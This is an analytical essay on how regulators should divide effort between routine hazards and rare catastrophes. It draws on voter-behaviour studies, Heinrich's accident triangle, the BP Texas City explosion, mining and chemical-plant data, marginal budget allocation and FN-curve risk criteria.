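Regulators answer to politicians, who answer to voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preventing disaster damage or for helping afterwards. They used data on the country's 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From federal spending records, they separated relief (such as payments to farmers for lost crops) from preparedness (such as flood defences and firefighter training). They added data on property and crop damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires.

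Their main regression related the incumbent party's vote share in a county to relief, preparedness and damage over the previous three years, and to the party's earlier vote there. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected the whole country at a particular election. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the incumbent party, roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

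Voters were indifferent to preparedness spending, although it appears to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49 million. The extra spending would have been $6.7 million, a return of about $7 per dollar within one term. They put the total return at about $15 per dollar when they included later terms, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value a year.

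The $15 figure is imprecise. Given the statistical uncertainty in their estimate, the one-term return could be from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and they acknowledge that the next project would probably return less if governments tackle the most urgent ones first. But even the low end exceeds the cost. During those years, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

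Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. They gave no detectable credit for relief that went to communities, such as clearing debris. Voters also did not respond more to spending in the last year before an election than to spending over three years, so the explanation has less to do with short memories than the paper's title implies. Because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, it is impossible to tell from the data whether voters dislike paying for prevention or simply like receiving cheques. The distinction matters little to a regulator, who sends out no cheques and whose work benefits everybody a little.

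Gasper and Reeves (2011) give voters more credit. They studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to how officials responded to it. Because voters were judging what officials did after the storm, when everyone could see it, the finding doesn't give officials much more reason to prepare.

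### Support that comes after the disaster

Public support for prevention can rise fast. In January 2005, California's water department published experts' warnings about weak levees in the Central Valley, which some called a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, and support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which most of the new defences wouldn't protect.

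Public concern can also fade quickly after a disaster. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, and some people may have cared less because repairs were under way. But something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, which led the federal government to start improving the city's levees. Officials moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

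An agency that depends on this kind of support gets most of its money just after a disaster, before it has had much time to work out how to spend it. After a long quiet period, its officials have only Sparrow's "zero zero, zero" to show when they ask to keep the budget.

### When fear pushes probability aside

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, described the opposite error in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. They may then demand protection from an unlikely danger almost as strongly as from a likely one.

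He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock. For a 1% chance of the shock, the typical answer was $7, and for a 99% chance it was $10. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. People took the probability into account when thinking about money, but almost ignored it when thinking about pain.

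Sunstein's own experiment was closer to a regulator's work. He asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. With the plain description, average offers rose from about $71 for a risk of 1 in a million to about $194 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. With the gruesome one, they rose from about $133 to about $241, so a tenfold increase in risk less than doubled the average offer. Fear can't fully explain why offers rose so little, because the questions were hypothetical and few people have a feel for the difference between such small risks. But for the same 1 in a million risk, the gruesome description nearly doubled the average offer.

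Sunstein and Zeckhauser extended the argument to governments in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011). They expected officials facing a frightened public to show an "action bias", a preference for acting even if the benefits are small.

In *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller (2008) compared two precautions against hijackers after the attacks of September 2001. Stronger cockpit doors were expected to cost about $800,000 per life saved. Armed air marshals cost about $900 million a year and were expected to save about five lives a year, or $180 million per life. Stewart and Mueller took $1 million to $10 million per life as the range that regulators normally accept, so the doors were good value and the marshals were far too expensive.

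These figures depend on a guess about how often hijackers would otherwise succeed. If the true danger were ten times greater, the marshals would cost $18 million per life saved, which is still above the range, but they would be worth having if it were a hundred times greater. Supporters could also argue that the marshals reassure passengers. That may justify some of the cost, though a government could probably reassure passengers for less money.

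### Which error to expect

Neglect and overreaction both come from responding badly to small probabilities. People treat a 1 in 200 chance of disaster as zero when nothing brings the disaster to mind, and as much higher than 1 in 200 when they can picture it clearly.

A recent disaster alone is not enough to produce overreaction. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more disaster damage did not get significantly more preparedness spending afterwards, and they suspect that only the most prominent disasters, such as Katrina, change policy. Overreaction seems most likely when a disaster has just dominated the news, people can blame someone for it, and officials can respond with a measure that the public will notice. Neglect is more likely after a long quiet period, when the precautions are dull, their benefits are spread thinly, and somebody else or a later director will bear the consequences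 of failure.

Voters may even reward prevention when they can see it. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and leaders on disaster preparation. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points in participating counties relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

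A regulator can tell a reasonable response from an overreaction by working out how much a disaster should change its estimated rate. The candid regulator put C's rate at 1 in 230 after thirty quiet years. If C happens the following year, her estimate rises to two disasters in 231 years, or about 1 in 115, and C's expected loss doubles from 43 deaths a year to 87. That is a good reason to do more about C, but an agency would need another reason to multiply its spending by ten, such as an investigation showing that the hazard was much worse than anyone had thought.

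The two errors can also appear in the same budget. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism. Preparedness spending rose to $3.55 a person if it includes a new, mostly terrorism-related programme of grants to fire departments. Hurricane Katrina struck eleven months after that period ended, but the levee work in New Orleans had already been behind schedule for decades.

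## Does policing routine violations also prevent disasters?

An agency would worry less about neglecting hazard C if its work on hazard R also made C less likely. Many safety managers think it does, because in their view small violations and large disasters have the same causes. If they are right, an agency that cuts deaths from R by 20% also cuts C's rate by 20%, from 1 in 200 a year to 1 in 250. It then saves 10 lives a year from R and, on average, another 10 from C, though it can count only the lives saved from R. If only a fifth of the improvement carries over to C, the average saving from C is 2 lives a year. If none of it does, the agency still has to choose between the two hazards.

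The agency can't find this out from its own disaster record, because a change of that size would take tens of thousands of years to show up. Researchers can instead compare many workplaces to see whether those with more small accidents also have more large ones.

### Heinrich's ratio

The belief in shared causes owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company. In a 1931 book, he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety trainers still draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. His data came from insurance claims and the records of the firms involved. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* puts the number of organisations at around 1,500, and *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* puts the number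 of incidents at about 50,000. The original records are no longer available, so nobody can check his calculations. The 300 is probably the least reliable of the three figures, since an accident that hurts nobody doesn't lead to an injury claim.

Heinrich wanted insurers to record the causes of accidents. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he complained that they attributed injuries to machines in their statistics. If a worker disobeyed instructions, took the guard off a lathe and hurt himself on the gears, the insurer filed the injury under "gears". Heinrich wanted the file to show that the worker had disregarded an instruction. He distinguished the cause (an unsafe practice) from the accident (the worker collides with something) and the injury (a broken arm). The same collision could also have caused a bruise or no injury, so stopping the unsafe practice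 prevents both the bruises and the broken arms.

Heinrich found in his files that about 1 accident in 330 caused a major injury. People have also read this ratio as a causal law, which would mean that halving the small accidents will halve the big ones. That follows only if all the accidents are of the same kind and how badly each one ends is a matter of luck.

Suppose a factory has 300 slips and 30 leaks of flammable gas a year. The slips never cause a major injury, and the leaks cause one a year, so the factory roughly fits Heinrich's triangle. A campaign against slips then halves them. Total accidents fall from 330 to 180, and the manager reports a 45% improvement, but the factory still has 30 leaks and one major injury a year.

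### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the stack, and injured 180 others.

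The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how BP relied on the wrong figures. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Yet between 2002 and 2004, the number of times liquid or gas escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 a year to 607. BP tracked that figure but did not use it to manage the refinery.

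The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, explained the mistake with a distinction engineers already used. *Personal safety* covers slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that mostly hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failing equipment, which can release dangerous materials or energy and kill many people at once, including neighbours. The panel found that BP managed personal safety fairly well at its five American refineries and had taken declining injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. It added that other companies had done the same.

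The refinery's safety record looked good partly because of how BP calculated its injury rate. The rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury, so a few deaths barely changed it. Twenty-three workers had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, three of them in 2004. The managers presented their lowest-ever rate two months after a contractor had fallen to his death inside a tower.

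The measurement problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled also arose at BP. Until 2003, bonuses at its Texas City refinery depended partly on the share of process-safety repairs and other actions that staff finished on time. The refinery then dropped this measure, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The process-safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had made a similar mistake by concentrating its planned inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had known for years that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of explosions. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and it promised to consider the risk of catastrophe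 when setting priorities. But it made only one planned process-safety inspection of the Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion, in 1998. Afterwards it found more than 300 wilful violations there and fined BP $21 million.

Inspectors at Texas City had plenty of violations to find, so the accident is poor evidence that regulators can learn nothing about large failures from small ones. Flammable material had escaped from the same vent stack in eight earlier incidents, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level indicator's range. These were small versions of the accident that eventually happened, but the injury rate excluded them because nobody was hurt.

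### Why two disasters are not enough

Five years later, a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps a worker off the job). People often cite the two accidents together as proof that injury rates are useless for predicting disasters.

Disasters at sites with good injury records show only that a good record doesn't rule out a disaster. Most sites in a well-run industry have good records, so most disasters could happen at such sites even if bad records were a real warning. Suppose 90 out of 100 plants have low injury rates and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, while the other 10 have high injury rates and three times the chance. On average, the 90 plants would have 0.09 disasters a year and the other 10 would have 0.03. Three-quarters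 of the disasters would happen at plants with good records, but an inspector would still be right to worry more about a plant with a bad one. To measure the connection, researchers also need data on sites that did not have disasters.

### Small accidents and deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore, who worked at a US government research laboratory, had such data. American mines must report their accidents to a federal regulator, which publishes them mine by mine. The researchers followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

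They first looked at each type of accident separately. They then put all the types into one calculation that also included the number of hours worked, since a mine with 500 workers will have more sprained ankles and more deaths than a mine with five.

| One more of these in a year | Odds of a death the next year, each type alone | Odds after allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
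| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 1.37 times as high |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times as high | No significant effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times as high | No significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 times as high | 1.02 times as high |

Much of the apparent link came from the size of the mines. Yorio and Moore warn that adjusting for size may hide some real effects, because size also influences the number of small accidents, so they report results with and without the adjustment. They found the same pattern when they grouped mines by working days lost to injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had about 17 times the odds of a death the following year, compared with mines that lost none. Adjusting for hours worked reduced this to 2.7 times. After the same adjustment, mines that lost 16 days or fewer were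 no more dangerous than mines that lost none.

After the adjustment, events without any injury still predicted deaths, while ordinary injuries did not. This may be because mines only have to report injury-free events if they are serious, such as a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes, an unplanned roof fall, an explosion of gas or dust, a flood, or a failure of the hoist that carries miners up and down. An event like this can easily kill someone the next time. The effect of each one was small, but ten more in a year would raise the odds of a death by about 22%.

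The study is of limited use to a regulator worried about hazard C, because Yorio and Moore counted only whether a mine had any deaths in a year. An explosion that killed 30 miners would count the same as a truck accident that killed one. Hardly any mine had more than one death in a year, so the study links minor accidents to individual deaths, which belong to hazard R. It also measures accidents rather than violations or inspections, and a mine where both injuries and deaths are common may just have more dangerous rock. Yorio and Moore tested whether the triangle exists, but left open whether its layers have the same causes. Earlier studies they review disagree about that.

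### Injury rates and major accidents at chemical plants

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) came closer to hazard C in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*. For 1996 to 2000, they matched the injury and illness rates that 1,086 American plants reported to OSHA with the accidental chemical releases that the same plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. They counted a release as major if it killed someone, did at least $100,000 of property damage, harmed the environment, or forced people to evacuate or take shelter. About 5% of the plants had at least one major release.

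Plants that had a major accident had lower injury rates than the others, at 2.6 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers against 3.5. This doesn't show that injuries protect a plant from explosions, because industries differ in both risks. Poultry processors, for example, injure many workers but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants injure few workers but hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals.

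Elliott and colleagues allowed for this with a score for the chemicals on each site. The law sets a threshold quantity for each dangerous substance, with lower thresholds for more dangerous ones. The score adds up, over all the substances,

log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ threshold)

A plant that keeps one substance at its threshold scores 0, and each doubling of the amount adds 1. A plant therefore scores 2 if it keeps one substance at four times its threshold or two substances each at twice their thresholds.

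Once the researchers compared plants with similar scores, injury rates no longer had a statistically significant link to major accidents in either direction. Plants with more than 10 injuries a year per 100 workers seemed to have more releases that injured people, but this could have been due to chance. Elliott and colleagues concluded that their data did not support the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of major accidents, and only marginally supported the idea that a high injury rate is a warning.

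The study could easily have missed a moderate link, because only 53 of the matched plants had a major accident. A release that does $100,000 of damage is also much less severe than one that kills 10,000 people. Still, the study suggests that injury rates are a poor guide for an agency that hopes to prevent disasters. In this sample, the plants with the highest injury rates tended to hold the least dangerous chemicals, so an agency that sent its inspectors wherever injuries were most common would have sent them to poultry plants and away from refineries.

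### Sorting incidents by what could have happened

The mining results suggest that some minor incidents deserve much more attention than others. In a related criticism of Heinrich, the safety writer Fred Manuele argued that severe injuries and deaths often happen without earlier, lesser accidents to warn of them, so reducing lesser accidents does not necessarily reduce severe injuries and deaths in proportion. Many safety specialists have since turned to precursors of serious injuries and fatalities, and sort incidents by what could have happened as well as by what did. For example, one worker sprains a wrist tripping on a kerb, and another sprains a wrist falling from a scaffold onto a heap of sand. Both count equally in an injury rate, but only the fall from the scaffold could easily have been fatal.

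The oil industry reports some of these incidents separately. A supplement to the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers' *Safety performance indicators* (2026) collects companies' own accounts of "high potential" events in 2025. The label generally means that someone could realistically have died in slightly different circumstances.

This is more useful than a list of minor injuries, but it depends on companies' judgement of what might have happened, and they may not want to look dangerous. High potential can also mean the potential to kill one person. A spanner that falls from a derrick and lands beside a worker is a serious threat to personal safety, but it has little to do with a blowout. An agency interested in hazard C needs to know which incidents came close to a disaster. Nuclear regulators have tried to calculate how close events at reactors came.

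### A missing handrail and a disabled alarm

Inspectors can apply the same reasoning to a violation before it has caused any incident. They can ask which disaster they are worried about, what would have to go wrong for it to happen, and whether the violation removes or weakens one of the safeguards against it. If it doesn't, correcting the violation may still save lives but will not make that disaster less likely.

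Suppose hazard C is a release of toxic gas from any of 100 similar tanks. The pressure in each tank surges about once in 200 years. An alarm then alerts the operators, who fail to stop the surge 1 time in 10. If they fail, a relief valve should send the gas somewhere safe, but it also fails 1 time in 10. Each tank therefore bursts about once in 20,000 years (1/200 × 1/10 × 1/10), and the 100 tanks together give C its usual rate of 1 in 200 a year.

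Suppose the operators of one tank disable its alarm because it keeps going off for no reason. Only the valve is left, so that tank's chance of bursting rises tenfold, to 1 in 2,000 a year. C's overall rate rises to about 1 in 183 a year, and its expected deaths rise by 4.5 a year, from 50 to 54.5. In any given year, by far the most likely result is still that no tank bursts.

The same plant has a walkway with a missing handrail, which adds a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal fall this year. That adds 0.01 expected deaths to hazard R and none to C. The two violations differ so much mostly because C is so large. If a burst tank would kill about 20 people instead of 10,000, the alarm and the handrail would matter about equally.

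A defender of Heinrich could reasonably reply that the missing handrail is still informative, because a manager who doesn't replace a handrail may not repair alarms either. Texas City's management did put off repairs of many kinds. But the chemical plant study found little sign that ordinary injuries help identify such managers, and an inspector who is already on site can test the alarms. It is more dangerous to assume that a plant with perfect handrails also maintains its alarms, because its managers may have spent the safety budget on whatever the injury rate measures.

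The answer can also depend on where the violation is. If the walkway leads to a valve that an operator must close by hand in an emergency, the handrail is part of a safeguard against the gas release, and its absence matters for C as well as R. An inspector with a standard checklist would record the same violation whether or not the walkway led to such a valve.

The test works only if someone has correctly identified the paths to disaster. At Texas City, the official hazard analysis had not identified the risk that the tower could overfill and send liquid out of the stack, so the refinery did not treat the tower's level instruments as critical or schedule them for priority maintenance. An inspector who relied on that analysis would have seen a faulty level indicator as a minor maintenance problem. To recognise the danger, she would have needed to understand the process herself, and the U.S.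 Chemical Safety Board found that only a limited number of OSHA's inspectors had the specialised training and experience to do so.

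## How should the budget be split when the probabilities are known?

Routine enforcement only partly protects against disasters, so the agency still has to decide how much to spend on each hazard. The decision is simplest if the agency knows both that C's rate is 1 in 200 a year and how much each extra unit of spending would reduce either hazard, though it usually knows neither.

### What the next unit of money prevents

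Suppose the agency has 10 units of money, each enough to pay a team of inspectors for a year. The teams visit the worst sites first, so each further unit achieves less than the one before. If the agency spends x units on R and y units on C, the expected deaths a year are

R: 50 × e^(−0.2x)

C: 50 × e^(−0.1y)

Each unit removes about 18% of the remaining deaths from R, but only about 10% of the remaining expected deaths from C.

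| Unit | Deaths a year it prevents if spent on R | Deaths a year it prevents if spent on C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| Second | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Third | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Fourth | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Fifth | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Sixth | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The agency should give each unit to the hazard where it will prevent more deaths. The first four units go to R, because even the fourth prevents 5.0 deaths there, while the first unit on C would prevent only 4.8. The next two go to C. When the money runs out, R has received six units and C has received four.

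If the agency can divide its units, it can do slightly better by spending until the last bit of money prevents the same expected loss on both hazards. This is the *marginal rule*. If the last bit prevented more deaths on R than on C, the agency could save lives by moving some money from C to R, so it would not yet have found the best split. With 10 units in all, the two rates are equal when

10 × e^(−0.2x) = 5 × e^(−0.1(10 − x))

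Taking logarithms gives 0.3x = 1 + ln 2, so x is about 5.6 and C gets the other 4.4. R then causes about 16.2 deaths a year and C causes an expected 32.3, for a total of 48.5. C still has twice the expected deaths of R because C is harder to reduce.

The rule doesn't automatically give a bigger hazard a bigger share. Suppose a third hazard killed 500 people in an average year, but each unit of spending reduced it by only 0.2%. The first unit would save one life, so the agency would do better to spend it on R, where even the tenth unit would save 1.5. The split also depends on the size of the budget. An agency with only three units should spend them all on R, while one with 20 should spend 11 of them on C.

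Small mistakes in the split hardly matter. An even split leaves about 48.7 expected deaths a year, only 0.2 more than the best one, and moving two units in either direction from the best split costs about two lives a year. Near the best split, money moved from one hazard to the other saves almost as many lives as it costs. Neglect is much more expensive. Spending everything on R leaves about 56.8 expected deaths a year, which adds up to nearly 250 unnecessary deaths over a 30-year career, and spending everything on C leaves 68.4. (An estimate of C's rate that is wrong by a factor of ten can do more damage than any of these.)

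This tolerance for error depends on each unit achieving a bit less than the last, which isn't true of every precaution. Half a flood wall, for example, may be no better than none. Suppose the only useful measure against C is a wall that costs 6 units and cuts expected deaths from C by 45%. Building the wall and spending the other 4 units on R leaves about 50 expected deaths a year in total. An even split leaves the wall unfinished and results in 68.4 expected deaths, compared with 56.8 if the whole budget goes to R. An agency in this position should compare whole projects, because if it considered only the next unit, it would never start the wall.

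The same reasoning can show whether the total budget is too small. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe efficient policy as reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction equals its benefit, and they value each expected death prevented at about $9 million. With the best split, the last unit spent on either hazard prevents about 3.2 deaths a year, worth about $29 million. If a unit costs $10 million, the government should give the agency more money.

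### Limits on frequency and size

So far, a death in a disaster has counted the same as a death in a separate accident. Some safety regulators give deaths in disasters more weight, and they often express this weight through an *FN-curve*. This graph shows the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. Hazard C would appear as a flat line at 1 in 200 that stops at 10,000 deaths.

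A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and object to any site whose curve rises above it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula as

F ≤ k / N^a

where k sets the height of the limit and a sets its steepness. If a is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and the textbook calls the limit risk-neutral. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and the limit is risk-averse.

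The British criterion began as a single point. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, and HSE warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended the point into a line by assuming that a is 1.

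The Dutch line is much steeper. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), the province's permit policy, sets the frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 or more deaths and lowers it a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. In the formula, k is 0.001 and a is 2. The Danish EPA's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) reports that European practice had converged on the same figures.

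| Deaths in one accident | British line, extended with a = 1 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than the British line for accidents with 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter for accidents with 1,000. But the lines have different purposes. A British site above the line is unacceptable unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it, and a site below it must still reduce its risk as far as reasonably practicable. Dutch authorities use their line as a reference and can approve a site above it if they explain why. *Societal risk criteria*, an article by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, describes the Dutch criterion as so restrictive that "it raises a question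 about its merits".

Dutch officials have also doubted the graph. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by a network of safety specialists, says an evaluation found that FN-curves poorly match how administrators and citizens think about risk. The national government therefore chose to map "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. South Holland also kept the FN-curve calculation, because so many people there live close to so much industry.

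If hazard C came from a single site, it would be 5,000 times too frequent for the British line and 500 million times too frequent for the Dutch one. A real regulator would demand major changes or close the site before deciding how to divide inspectors' time. But it could not use either line to decide how much to spend on a site that complied. A limit on each site also does not limit the national total. A country with 1,000 independent sites that each just met the British criterion should expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every five years.

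The Netherlands has used both approaches in its flood policy. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports that the older standards for flood defences relied largely on cost-benefit analysis, which is close to the marginal rule, and did not consider loss of life separately. The standards in force since 2017 draw on a method that calculates three acceptable probabilities of flooding, one based on costs and benefits, one on the risk to each person, and one on the risk of many deaths at once. TU Delft explains that an authority can then choose the strictest.

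### What extra weight would cost

In the two-hazard example, the loss from giving extra weight to deaths from C is easy to calculate. Suppose the agency counts each death from C as two, three or more deaths from R, then divides its 10 units by the marginal rule.

| Weight on each death from C | Units spent on R | Units spent on C | Actual expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 48.5 |
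| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 56.1 |
| 5.5 or more | 0 | 10 | 68.4 |

Compared with equal weights, a weight of 2 raises deaths from R by 9.5 a year, or about 285 over thirty years. It lowers the chance that C occurs in those thirty years from about 9.3% to 7.4%. On average, the net effect is nearly three more deaths a year. If a million people are equally exposed to both hazards, each person's chance of dying from one of them this year rises from 48.5 to 51.3 in a million. It is hard to see how the agency could justify this to them on grounds of safety alone.

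The extra deaths from R are even harder to defend if they fall on a small group. HSE treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for almost any group of workers, and sets the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000. If everyone R kills is one of 20,000 roofers, a roofer's risk is about 1 in 1,240 a year with equal weights. With a weight of 2 on deaths from C, it rises to about 1 in 780, which is above the limit for workers.

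Some formulas give large accidents far more weight than this. Dutch engineers have proposed scoring an activity by its expected deaths plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll typically strays from its average. R has an expected toll of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so it scores 71. C has the same expected toll but a standard deviation of about 705, so it scores about 2,170. An agency minimising the sum of the two scores would spend all 10 units on C.

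### Whether 10,000 deaths at once are worse

A disaster can do much harm beyond the deaths it causes. A town that loses 10,000 people may also lose its hospital staff, its main employers and its local government, and the survivors may leave. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that the damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear crisis spread through the whole Japanese economy and then to the country's trading partners. The stated purpose of the Dutch reference line is to prevent this kind of social disruption.

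This is a good reason to count the disruption, but not to multiply the deaths. A fixed formula applies the same multiplier whether the deaths would wipe out a small town or be spread across a large city. If analysts think the wider damage from C would be as bad as another 5,000 deaths, they can add it to the consequences. C's expected loss then rises from 50 to 75 a year, and the marginal rule moves about 1.4 units from R to C. With this approach, analysts have to state what the wider damage would be, so other people can check their estimate.

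The steep Dutch line also gives absurd results if anyone uses it to measure how bad accidents are. It allows accidents with one death 100 million times as often as accidents with 10,000, so it would make one accident with 10,000 deaths as bad as 100 million separate deaths, several times the population of the Netherlands. Its defenders can correctly reply that it is only a reference for permits at individual sites, but an agency still shouldn't use it to divide a budget.

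Irreversible damage is a better candidate for extra weight. HSE says a regulator might give weight to the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations, as well as to the death of a child or death from a dreaded disease, but that there are no generally agreed values for such weights. Every death is irreversible, so the extra weight has to be for other damage, such as poisoned land or the loss of a society's ability to recover. If a disaster destroyed that ability, the people living at the time could not repair the damage, and their descendants would bear it too.

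The most extreme case is a disaster that kills everyone, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Anyone who thinks those lives matter will consider it enormously important that at least a few people survive. People who deny that someone who never exists has lost anything will give extinction much less extra weight. Even if the argument for extra weight is correct, it doesn't apply to hazard C, because a country that loses 10,000 people will still have future generations. The number of deaths alone is therefore a poor guide to when this weight should apply.

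TU Delft gives a simpler motive for steep limits, which is that the public dislikes large accidents. A government may reasonably respect that dislike, especially if people understand that doing so will lead to more deaths on average. But they may not understand this. People notice an explosion that kills 1,000 and hardly notice 1,000 separate road deaths, so their stronger dislike of large accidents may come partly from attention rather than considered judgement.

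British practice is mixed on whether to give large accidents extra weight. The withdrawn guidance for inspectors cited research that questioned doing so with an explicit mathematical formula, and it made expected deaths the preferred measure. Yet British law requires a firm to take a precaution unless the cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The inspectors' guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit before becoming grossly disproportionate. At that upper figure, a firm might have to spend £16.5 million to prevent one expected death. Officials can therefore still give large accidents extra weight case by case, but outsiders will find it harder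 to see how much.

### When firms and insurers can do part of the work

Courts can make firms pay for the harm they cause, and insurers can charge careless firms more, so the agency may not have to control both hazards alone. Both methods work best for frequent, separate accidents like those in R, because most firms can afford to pay for one accident at a time and insurers have enough past claims to set a price. If these pressures halved the deaths from R before the agency spent anything, the best split would become 3.3 units for R and 6.7 for C, with about 38.5 expected deaths a year. Better liability rules for routine harms can therefore let the regulator spend more of its budget on catastrophic ones.

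Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that house fires are mostly independent, so an insurer can cover the few houses that burn with premiums from the many that don't. An earthquake damages all the houses at once, much as many loans went bad together in the 2008 financial crisis.

The right mix also depends on who causes the disaster. Nobody is legally liable for a hurricane, so for natural hazards Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour warnings, building codes and insurance. They caution that subsidised insurance encourages people to build in dangerous places. Where many parties endanger a resource they share, an agreement is fairly easy if the parties are alike, but much harder if they differ as much as the United States and China do on climate change.

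For dangerous activities that one firm controls, such as a deepwater oil well, Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a system with two parts. First, the firm would be liable for all the damage it causes, whether or not it was negligent. When they wrote, American law capped liability for damage from an offshore spill at $75 million unless the firm had been grossly negligent or reckless. The firm would also have to prove that it could pay for most accidents. For deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, they suggest initially requiring proof that it could pay $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Second, the firm would pay a yearly tax equal to the expected damage beyond what it could pay.

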